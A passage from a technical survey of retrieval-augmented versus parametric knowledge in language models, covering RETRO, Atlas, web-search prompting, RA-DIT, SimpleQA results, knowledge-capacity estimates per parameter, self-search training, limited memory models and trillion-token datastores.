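RETRO achieved that score without using its huge datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues gave it the top 20 Wikipedia passages that DPR had found for each question, instead of its own nearest neighbours. Fusion-in-Decoder also used DPR passages, but it read up to 100 of them, while RETRO did not improve with more than 20. RETRO's weakness therefore seems to be in how it uses the passages. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that T5's encoder-decoder design and training make its decoder rely heavily on the encoder's output, while RETRO relies less on its retrieved text.

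A model can also predict text better without getting its facts right, because bits per byte is an average over every token and most tokens depend on grammar, style or topic. In one sample, the team gave RETRO the opening "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build". With retrieval switched off, it soon drifted to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos. With retrieval on, it stayed with beavers throughout but wrote that they build "their houses called beaver dams", although one of the passages it had just retrieved gave the correct name, lodges. The second sample is a much better continuation, but it would be marked wrong as an answer to a question about where beavers live.

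### Atlas: retrieval with 64 examples

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) returned to question answering in *Atlas*, comparing a retrieval model with large models at few-shot learning. Atlas combines a Fusion-in-Decoder reader of up to 11 billion parameters with Contriever, a BERT-sized retriever trained without labelled passages. In joint pre-training, the retriever fetches 20 passages for a text with 15% of its tokens masked, and the reader fills in the missing tokens. The datastore holds about 37 million passages from Wikipedia and 350 million from the wider web.

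The retriever learns from the reader's own probabilities. For a query *q*, a correct output *a* and retrieved passages *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*K*</sub>, the program runs the reader on each passage alone and notes how probable it makes the correct output. Dividing by the total gives a target for each passage:

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = *p*<sub>LM</sub>(*a* | *d*<sub>*k*</sub>, *q*) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>LM</sub>(*a* | *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, *q*)

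The retriever has its own probabilities *p*<sub>RETR</sub>(*d*<sub>*k*</sub> | *q*), computed from inner products as in REALM. Training brings them closer to the targets by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub> log [*p*<sub>*k*</sub> / *p*<sub>RETR</sub>(*d*<sub>*k*</sub> | *q*)]

The team calls this perplexity distillation. The invented example used earlier for REALM, a sentence about the United Kingdom's currency with the word "pound" missing, gives these targets:

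| Passage about | Retriever's probability | Reader's probability of "pound" | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK Parliament | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Sterling | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| The currency of Peru | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Atlas's training changes each passage's score in proportion to its target minus its current probability, which is +0.54 for the sterling passage. REALM's rule gave a similar +0.50. The two rules differ more when the retriever gives the best passage a very low probability. If the sterling passage had a probability of 0.01 and the Parliament passage 0.79, REALM's multiplier for sterling would shrink to about 0.07, because REALM multiplies by the passage's current probability, while the gap in Atlas would be 0.83.

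The choice of rule made little difference. Izacard and colleagues compared four rules on a 3-billion-parameter version, including one based on REALM's marginal likelihood, and found that none was consistently best. They chose perplexity distillation because it was stable and required little computation.

Pre-training with retrieved passages mattered far more. With 64 training examples, a closed-book version scored 6.5 on a slightly filtered version of Natural Questions, and a version without joint pre-training scored 9.0. A version that pre-trained with retrieved passages but kept its retriever frozen during that stage scored 39.9. Training the retriever as well, by perplexity distillation, raised the score to 45.0. With 1,024 examples, that advantage disappeared. The team concluded that pre-training mainly teaches the reader model to use and combine what the retriever finds. This fits the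 result for Fusion-in-Decoder, which also needed training with many passages.

The full 11-billion-parameter Atlas outscored every large closed-book model in the comparison. The scores below are for 64 examples, and the TriviaQA column uses the Wikipedia test.

| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 29.9 | 71.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 28.2 | 61.3 |
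| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 35.5 | 72.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 39.6 | 81.4 |
| Atlas | 11 billion | 42.4 | 84.7 |

PaLM has about fifty times as many parameters as Atlas but scored 2.8 points lower on Natural Questions. The lead is small, and the comparison favored Atlas because Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 64 examples, while the other models only saw them in their input. Size was also only a rough guide to stored knowledge here, as it had been with T5. Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. After fine-tuning on the full training set, Atlas scored 60.4 on Natural Questions, nearly 24 points above the best closed-book T5 of the same size.

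### Moving Atlas from 2017 to 2020

Izacard and colleagues repeated the datastore swap that Lewis and colleagues had tried with RAG, and added a closed-book model for comparison. They picked questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020. The footballer Theo Walcott, for example, played for Arsenal in 2017 and for Everton in 2020. They fine-tuned Atlas on 248 such questions with the answers from one of the two years, then tested it on 806 others with a copy of Wikipedia from either year.

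| Year of the training answers | Year of the Wikipedia copy | Correct for 2017 | Correct for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5% | 60.5% |

Atlas answered according to the copy of Wikipedia it was given, even when all its training answers came from a different year. The closed-book T5 never got more than 12.1% right. After training on 2020 answers, it answered only 3.6% of the 2020 questions correctly, probably because its pretraining text was from before 2020.

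After the switch to the 2020 copy of Wikipedia, Atlas still gave the 2017 answer to about one question in ten. It was wrong on around 40% of questions even when the training answers and the Wikipedia copy came from the same year.

### Where Atlas fell behind

Izacard and colleagues also tested Atlas on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects ranging from high-school mathematics to professional law. Guessing gives 25%. With five examples per subject, Atlas scored 47.9%, ahead of GPT-3 (43.9%) but well behind Gopher (60.0%) and Chinchilla (67.5%). Atlas tended to favour certain answer letters, so the team ran each question four times with the letters rotated and added up the probabilities. Without this correction, Atlas scored 43.4%.

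Retrieval raised Atlas's MMLU score about seven points above the 36.1 scored by a closed-book T5 of the same size. But the answers to exam questions can seldom be looked up directly, and the text of the correct option appeared in the top 25 passages for only 30% of the questions. In a manual check of 50 questions that Atlas had answered correctly, the passages contained everything needed for 26% of them, some useful background for 44% and nothing obviously helpful for 28%. For the remaining 2%, a passage included the exam question itself with its answer.

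Atlas's gap to Chinchilla was smallest in science and mathematics, at 16 points, and largest in the social sciences, at 25, which suggests that it didn't come mainly from a datastore's inability to calculate. Fine-tuning on 95,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests closed much of the gap, bringing Atlas to 66.0 with no more text to search than before. At least part of what Atlas had lacked was therefore skill with such questions, which Chinchilla could show after only five examples.

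### Web search with unmodified models

Atlas and RETRO both needed special training to use retrieved text. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) tried retrieval on unmodified Gopher models in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*. Their program sends the question to Google Search word for word, takes the text of the top 20 pages and splits it into six-sentence paragraphs. It ranks the paragraphs by a word-matching formula and keeps the best 50. The model then receives 15 worked examples, each with evidence, a question and an answer, followed by one of the paragraphs and the new question.

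The model writes four answers for each paragraph, making 200 candidates in total, and the program chooses one. The simplest rule picks the answer the model gave the highest probability. A better rule also uses other probabilities, especially how likely the question is given the paragraph and the answer. This penalises answers that appear in the paragraph but have little to do with the question. To keep the comparison fair, the closed-book model also produces 200 answers, and the program picks the most probable one.

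The table shows results for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on four tests. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, contradicts it or has too little information to judge it. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several unstated reasoning steps, such as "Could a sloth hypothetically watch an entire episode of Scrubs underwater?" Under oracle retrieval, the model receives the passages that each test's creators marked as evidence.

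| Test | Closed-book | Search, simple rule | Search, better rule | Oracle retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
| HotpotQA | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| FEVER | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

Much of the gain came from trying many paragraphs. When the model wrote a single answer from a single paragraph, search raised its score on Natural Questions only from 21.7 to 23.1. The 50 paragraphs from the search results contained the right answer for 85% of the questions. On HotpotQA they contained it for only 55.5%, because a search for the whole question often misses one of the documents needed to answer it.

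Lazaridou and colleagues then ran the same procedure with smaller Gopher models. The 7-billion-parameter model with search outscored the 280-billion-parameter model without it on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It needed only five paragraphs to do so, and the team concluded that "searching the Internet is worth more than 273 billion parameters". On Natural Questions, the 1-billion-parameter model with search also outscored the 280-billion-parameter model without it.

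This is a cleaner comparison than the one between Atlas and PaLM. The small and large models belonged to one family, trained on the same amount of text from the same collection, and received no fine-tuning. The small model with search also needed no more computation per question than the large one without it. But the closed-book Gopher was easy to beat. It scored 25.8 on Natural Questions, below the 27.0 of the smallest fine-tuned T5, which has 223 million parameters. The result shows that search can make up for smaller size when neither model was trained for the task, though both models still got most of the questions wrong.

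The small models gained much less on FEVER and StrategyQA. Below 7 billion parameters, the closed-book models scored close to chance on both, and search made little difference. Lazaridou and colleagues inferred that retrieval can help a model that already reasons well but can't make up for a lack of reasoning ability.

### Seven billion parameters against 65 billion

In *RA-DIT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) used less retrieval training than Atlas, which had a long pre-training phase, but more than Gopher, which had none. They fine-tuned Meta's pre-trained Llama models briefly on 20 datasets, mostly with a retrieved passage in front of each question. Some of those passages were irrelevant, so the model learned to ignore bad results and answer from its parametric knowledge. In a separate step, they trained the retriever to prefer passages that make the correct answer more probable, as in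 Atlas. At test time, the model answers from each of ten passages separately, and the system combines the probabilities much as RAG-Sequence does.

The largest version, with 65 billion parameters, did slightly better than Atlas after fine-tuning on 64 examples per task, averaging 60.9 against 56.8 over eight tasks, even though it used one model for all the tasks and Atlas used a separate model for each. It led by about a point on Natural Questions (43.5 against 42.4), but Atlas was ahead on TriviaQA.

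To test the effect of model size, Lin and colleagues paired an untuned retriever with the fine-tuned models at 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters. On several tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model with more than one retrieved passage beat the original 65-billion-parameter Llama without retrieval. Retrieval narrowed the gap between small and large models most on simple lookups, where the system has to supply one missing fact about a person or thing.

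The original Llama was at a disadvantage here because it had not had the fine-tuning. It scored 1.3 on T-REx, one of the lookup tasks, when given no examples, and 52.1 with five examples in its input. Many of the facts were evidently already stored in the model, but without examples it did not produce them in the form that the test accepts. A small model's win over Llama without examples is therefore weak evidence about knowledge, and a win over Llama with five examples is stronger evidence.

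Larger models still did clearly better on HotpotQA and on Wizard of Wikipedia, a test of informed conversation. One HotpotQA question asks how many inhabitants a coastal town had in June 2016, and identifies the town only as the place where the Oxley Highway ends. The top-ranked passage was about a different road, in an electorate named Oxley. The second passage described the town, Port Macquarie, and gave its population as 45,698. Lin and colleagues found that most passages retrieved for HotpotQA questions did not help answer them. In some of those cases, the fine-tuned model answered correctly from knowledge stored in its parameters instead of the passage. That would favour a larger model, which usually stores more knowledge.

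## The case for parameters: what large models know without looking anything up

Atlas and RA-DIT beat closed-book models from 2023 or earlier. Newer closed-book models store far more facts, and Natural Questions and TriviaQA are now too easy to show differences among the best. Defenders of parametric knowledge attribute this progress largely to size and expect larger models to store still more facts.

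*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) makes the argument most forcefully by separating skills from facts. Skills such as parsing a sentence or working through a calculation follow general rules, so better training can fit them into fewer parameters. Facts don't compress in this way. For example, a hacking contest called USTC Hackergame started in 2014, and a model that hasn't stored that date can't work it out by reasoning. If a model can guess that an institution dates from between 1500 and 2025, it still needs about 9 bits of information to pick the right year from the roughly 500 possibilities (log<sub>2</sub> 500 ≈ 9). A model that answers many such questions must have enough parameters to hold the answers.

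### Closed-book scores since 2024

When OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, the best model Wei and colleagues tested was o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering. It got 42.7% of the questions right, while GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, got 8.6%.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found many problems with SimpleQA, including some incorrect reference answers and 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The Google team kept 1,000 questions, no two from the same source page, and allowed a margin of error for many numerical answers. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o and two other models had all got wrong, which may be why GPT-4o does worse on the new set.

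The 2026 figures come from a secondary source, Wizwand's February results table *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*. Its scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are close to those Haas and colleagues measured without search, which suggests the newer scores are closed-book too. The table below combines the three sources and gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
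|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 34.4 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 39.8 |
| o3 | – | 51.6 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.3 | – |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 74.0 | – |

The best score rose by more than 30 points in about fifteen months. Some of that gain may not reflect new knowledge, because SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024 and could have entered later training data. SimpleQA Verified reuses the same questions, so testing on it can't show whether this happened.

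Scores have also risen on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the company Artificial Analysis. It scores models from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong answers but not abstentions, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets zero. The best score at the test's launch was 4.8. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, and in September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The rise overstates the growth in knowledge, because a model can also improve its score by guessing less. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but scored only 20 on the index.

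Small closed-book models have gained much less. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 Nano answered 10.2% of questions correctly, about a fifth of GPT-5's score. Part of the difference is that Nano declined 57.8% of the questions, but it was right on only 24.2% of those it attempted. The largest models still miss at least a quarter of SimpleQA questions, while Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores when models can use tools such as search.

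### Size or better training?

AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so the scores above can't show how much of the improvement came from added parameters. Li tested this on open models, whose sizes are known. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, about 1,300 of them after a check for ambiguous names. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy *A* followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count *N*:

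*A* = α log<sub>10</sub> *N* + β, with α ≈ 15.9 percentage points

Each tenfold increase in model size added about 16 points of accuracy, and each doubling added just under 5. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models.

Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on Li's questions at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. An earlier estimate, the "densing law", says that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, which would mean a gain of about 1.3 points a month. Newer models clearly do better on reasoning tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month.

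The method biases the result somewhat towards size, because Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing capability and dropped the roughly 15% that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. SimpleQA had no such filter, and its scores correlated with size nearly as strongly and barely changed over time, although Li had figures for only ten models. The data are also consistent with a gain of up to about 4 points a year at constant size, and they start too late to include earlier advances such as Chinchilla outperforming the much larger Gopher.

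If Li is right, however, the result is also a good reason to give small models retrieval. A closed-book model needs a hundred times as many parameters to gain 32 points, and better training is unlikely to close that gap for a small model.

A large model can take less computation to run if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many blocks of parameters for each token. Bojie Li found that knowledge in such models depended more on the total number of parameters than on the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found the same in a controlled experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). Their models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size. The unused parameters still take up memory, though.

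### How many bits fit in a parameter

A model's capacity is hard to measure with real text, because nobody knows exactly how much information the text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by training models on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, which a program turned into sentences such as "She completed her education with a focus on Communications."

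Every attribute came from a list of known length. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, describing one person takes

log<sub>2</sub>(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

not counting the name. The place of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer.

They then worked out how much of this a trained model had stored. For *N* people and a model with *P* parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

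*R* = [*N* log<sub>2</sub>(*N*<sub>0</sub> / *e*<sup>*p*<sub>1</sub></sup>) + *N* log<sub>2</sub>(*S*<sub>0</sub> / *e*<sup>*p*<sub>2</sub></sup>)] / *P*

*N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of possible names (160 million) and *S*<sub>0</sub> is the product inside the logarithm above. The losses *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> measure how badly the model predicts names and attributes. Each is the average of −ln of the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that always gives the right attributes a probability of 1 has *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and gets credit for all 47.6 bits per person. One that guesses at random gives the right combination a probability of 1/*S*<sub>0</sub>, so *e*<sup>*p*<sub>2</sub></sup> equals *S*<sub>0</sub> and the credit is zero.

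Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. After fine-tuning on questions, the models could use this knowledge to answer questions like "What is Anya Forger's birthday?"

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on strings of random tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carries 11 bits. The amount memorised is the number of bits needed to encode the data without the model, minus the number needed with it. If training raises the probability of the correct token from 1/2,048 to 1/2, the model has stored 10 of that token's 11 bits. They added data until the total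 number of bits memorised stopped rising.

The two experiments measured different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything in the training data, since random strings have no grammar or meaning to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, though their models also had to learn the sentences around them and connect each fact to the right name. Their figure of 2 bits per parameter is therefore more relevant to question answering. Neither figure holds for every setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and its own small models, and got about 0.78 bits per parameter.

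At 2 bits each, 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. RAG's 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words take up about 13 gigabytes, at roughly six bytes a word, but most of those bytes don't encode facts. A sample biography from Allen-Zhu and Li is about 330 bytes long and conveys 47.6 bits, or 6 bytes, of information about the person. The rest is grammar and phrasing that a model doesn't need to memorise separately for each person. If Wikipedia were equally dense, RAG's passages would contain about a quarter of a gigabyte of facts, and a 7-billion-parameter model could hold several times that.

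Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that such a model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, some 20.5 billion words. That assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, but their own sample biography has nearly 0.9. Wikipedia may well be denser still, because real facts come from much longer lists than 300 universities. Li cites a very different estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024), that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take around a trillion parameters.

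Actual models also learn under worse conditions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for facts presented 100 times fell by a factor of 20. If this result extends from the much smaller models they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model storing 1 bit per parameter would hold 875 megabytes of such facts without junk and about 44 megabytes with it. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a website's name might mark a Wikipedia article, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Without the marker, presenting the facts 1,000 times amid junk gave a capacity only 1.3 times lower than presenting them 100 times without junk.

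Storing facts in parameters doesn't necessarily save disk space either. Seven billion parameters at the usual 16 bits take up 14 gigabytes, slightly more than RAG's text, although an index of passage vectors adds a lot to the size of a datastore. Allen-Zhu and Li halved the size of their models with almost no loss of knowledge by rounding each parameter to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits cut the amount of knowledge the models could store by more than half.

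### Facts a model holds but doesn't produce

Closed-book scores may understate what a model has stored. One hint is that Llama did much better on the T-REx lookups once it had five examples to follow. The wording of the training text also affects whether a model can answer questions about what it has stored. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on a single version of each biography could recite it word for word yet answer almost no questions about it.

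*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test of recall. Its questions cover topics that many users ask about, and Wikipedia supports every answer. Since models have probably seen Wikipedia in training, a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to store or recall the fact, rather than that the fact was missing from its training data. Like the older question sets, this test would also suit a system that searches Wikipedia.

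Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, tried to improve recall by training models to search their own memory. The model writes a query as if it had a search engine, makes up the results, and answers from them. Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and a program adjusts it towards the attempts that earn more reward. A correct answer earns 1 in the required format and 0.9 otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0.1 in the required format and 0 otherwise.

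Fan and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table shows the average exact-match score across six question sets, four of which need several facts per answer.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no extra training | 20.7 | 25.0 |
| Google search, no extra training | 24.9 | 39.2 |
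| Reinforcement learning with ordinary reasoning | 26.5 | 38.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-search | 35.2 | 43.1 |
| Self-search model given real search results (best setting) | 41.9 | 41.6 |

The self-search models beat the models that had Google. But they had been trained on thousands of questions from two of the six sets, while the models with Google had no such training and received at most three passages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning with ordinary reasoning already gave 13.6 of the 18.1 points gained. Some of the improvement may also come from the wording of the answers, which affects exact-match scores.

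Real search results then raised the smaller Llama's average by nearly 7 points. They also helped both Qwen models that Fan and colleagues tested, raising the 7-billion-parameter one from 30.2 to 47.9. Only the 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse with them. So training can bring out more of what a model has stored, but most of these models had not stored enough.

Fan and colleagues also had untrained models answer each question 1,024 times. On TriviaQA, at least one attempt was right for 81.2% of questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 81.4% with the 70-billion-parameter version. That many attempts leave plenty of room for lucky guesses, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the small model knows nearly as much as the large one. A user also needs a single answer, and when the team picked each model's most frequent one, adding more attempts barely helped, possibly because a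 model tends to repeat the same mistakes.

More reasoning at answer time has a smaller and less reliable effect. Li compared 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The average gain was 2.3 points, but results ranged from a loss of 11 to a gain of 17.3, and 12 models did not improve. Many of the losses occurred because models declined to answer more questions. Thinking helped most on moderately obscure facts and not at all on the most obscure, which fits the idea that reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact but can't supply a missing one.

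### Knowing enough to search

Search itself may depend on parametric knowledge, because a model has to decide what to search for and which results to trust. In the HotpotQA question about the Oxley Highway, for example, a model that already knows which town the question refers to can look up its population without having to identify the town first.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The self-search models had practised only on results they wrote themselves, yet they could use a real search engine without further training. They generally did better than models trained specifically for search, and with fewer searches. Fan and colleagues then let the models rely on memory after the first search unless they seemed uncertain, meaning that their probabilities became more spread out as they wrote the query. This cut the number of searches by 20% to 42%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's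 average score rose by 1.5 points, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's fell by 3.4.

None of this separates stored knowledge from search skill, since the same training also taught the models to break a question into smaller searches. If stored knowledge made a big difference to searching, larger models should benefit more from real results. The Qwen models did, with the 7-billion-parameter version leading the 3-billion-parameter one by about 4 points without search and about 15 with it. But the larger Llama model's 8-point lead disappeared once both Llama models could search. Fan and colleagues suspected that the larger Llama had trouble with real results because they differed from the ones it had learned to write for itself.

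## The case for dividing the work between parameters and retrieval

If better training can compress skills but not facts, as Li argues, a small model could keep the skills in its weights and leave the facts to a datastore. Supporters of this division agree with advocates of retrieval that facts are better kept as text, but they also accept that a model needs a fair number of parameters to understand the question and reason about what it finds. *When Not to Trust Language Models* had instead divided the work by whether a fact was well known or obscure.

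Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses the term "cognitive core" for "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", a definition quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. In a podcast interview quoted in Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, he said that even a billion parameters might be enough. He guessed that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with such a model, which might have to look facts up but would detect when it lacked one.

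In 2024 remarks reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison, Karpathy also described an obstacle, which is that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A model that learns to reason from web pages also learns many of the facts on them. He thought it would take a large model to rewrite the training text into a better form for small ones, so he expected models to grow before they could shrink. These are predictions, but researchers have since tested one way of separating reasoning from knowledge.

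### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed what a model learns from each sentence. One example sentence says that Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio. The parameters should store the general knowledge that people have a birth date and a birthplace, because it is useful in every biography. The date and the town apply only to Napoleon, so they go into a database, where each entry links an entity and a relation (Napoleon, birth date) to a value.

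GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and the team used these annotations to train a smaller model that marked up a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced 54.6 million database entries and a version of the text with lookups written into it. A new model trains on that version and learns to write the lookups and continue from the values they return. The loss excludes the returned values, so wrong predictions of those tokens never change the parameters, and training does little to make the model memorise the facts. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text.

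Zhao and colleagues compared a 382-million-parameter model of this kind with an ordinary one of the same size, trained on the same text. They used FactScore, which splits generated biographies into single statements and measures the share that a trusted source supports. The ordinary model scored 14.0 and the model with the database scored 31.9, close to the 34.0 scored by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

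The results on T-REx, where the model completes a short statement, were less clear. When the right word only had to appear among the first five, the database raised the score from 52.0 to 58.1, while Llama 2 scored 60.5. When the first token had to be right, the database made almost no difference (34.6 against 34.5), and Llama 2 scored 44.4. Ordinary retrieval also did better than the database on T-REx. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 75.8 when given the four most relevant Wikipedia articles, while a model of the same design with the database scored 58.7. On FactScore, the model with the database scored higher, 23.9 to 20.1.

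The Cornell group now calls such systems limited memory language models. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the database entries with free stretches of text, since many facts don't fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. Their model doesn't write out a query either. It produces a special token that marks the start of a fact, and the program uses the model's internal vector at that point to search an index. It then inserts the best match into the text. Training again ignores the facts:

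*L*<sub>NTP</sub> = −Σ<sub>*t* ∉ *M*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>)

This is the ordinary loss for predicting each token *x*<sub>*t*</sub> from those before it, except that the sum skips the set *M* of positions inside facts. A second loss, similar to DPR's, trains the search. It brings the vector at the start of a fact closer to the vector of a question that the fact answers and moves it away from the vectors of other questions.

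The table shows results for a 360-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text, with 240 million Wikipedia facts in its index. The last column gives results for SmolLM2, an ordinary model almost five times as large, trained on 11 trillion tokens.

| Test | Ordinary 360M | Co-LMLM 360M | Co-LMLM, index switched off | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 | 45.1 |
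| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 | 24.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 | 57.2 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 | 17.5 |

With its index, the small model scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, twice what Haas and colleagues measured for GPT-5 Nano without search. It lost nearly all of that score when the index was switched off, so the facts behind those answers were evidently in the index and not in the weights. The separation is incomplete, though, since the model still got a third of the T-REx statements right without the index.

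Feldman and colleagues also found that Co-LMLM did about as well as the ordinary model on standard tests of language understanding. This supports the idea that a model can store fewer facts without losing skills, but the evidence covers only very small models, which have limited reasoning skills to lose. The larger SmolLM2 still scored higher on TriviaQA and T-REx. On PopQA, most of Co-LMLM's errors came from retrieving the wrong fact, and on some tests it also failed to search when it should have. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

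Other designs put the memory inside the model. *MeKi* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model fetches the current token's vector, adjusts it to the context and adds it to the layer's output. Fetching a vector takes almost no computation, so the tables can sit in a phone's storage instead of its working memory. With 1.7 billion ordinary parameters and 1.1 billion in tables, MeKi averaged 59.7 on ten tests of science, common sense and reading, close to the 60.5 of an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. None of the ten is an open factual test like Natural Questions. Engram, a related design from 2026, looks up short sequences of tokens instead of single ones. Feldman and colleagues point out that people can't directly inspect or edit what such memories hold, so these tables expand a model's parametric memory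 rather than replace it with a datastore.

### A datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens

Limited memory models need special training from the start. Other researchers have paired ordinary models with datastores of different sizes to measure how far retrieval can substitute for parameters.

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built MassiveDS, a public datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. Most of it is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, code and two copies of Wikipedia. Shao and colleagues used it to answer questions, whereas RETRO's developers had used a datastore of similar size only to test text prediction. They gave unmodified models the top three retrieved passages and five worked examples.

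Building a separate index for every datastore size would have taken too much computation, so the researchers searched the full datastore once, kept a long list of candidate passages for each question, and then discarded candidates at random. If each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of staying, the remaining list looks like the result of searching a random tenth of the datastore.

On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, scores rose each time the datastore grew. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 beat both the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 without retrieval. On MMLU and on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, the smaller model never overtook the larger one. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's scores with different datastores.

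| Datastore | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 26.6 | 36.6 | 45.8 |
| Wikipedia (2018) | 72.6 | 34.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |
| Books | 70.5 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| MassiveDS | 77.0 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 49.3 |

On Natural Questions, the trillion-token datastore MassiveDS improved results no more than Wikipedia alone did, as one would expect of a test built on Wikipedia. The wider collection did help on TriviaQA. MassiveDS's main advantage is that it did well on all four tests, so its users don't have to guess in advance which collection holds the answer. Even with the extra text, the retriever mostly chose passages from suitable sources, such as scientific papers for medical questions.

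The retriever still missed many useful passages. When Shao and colleagues fetched 500 passages and had a second model reorder them, scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions improved. Reordering them by overlap with the correct answer, which is only possible in an experiment, gave much better results. A larger datastore also contains more copies of the same text, which can take up the limited space in the model's input. Removing duplicates helped scores on Natural Questions keep rising.

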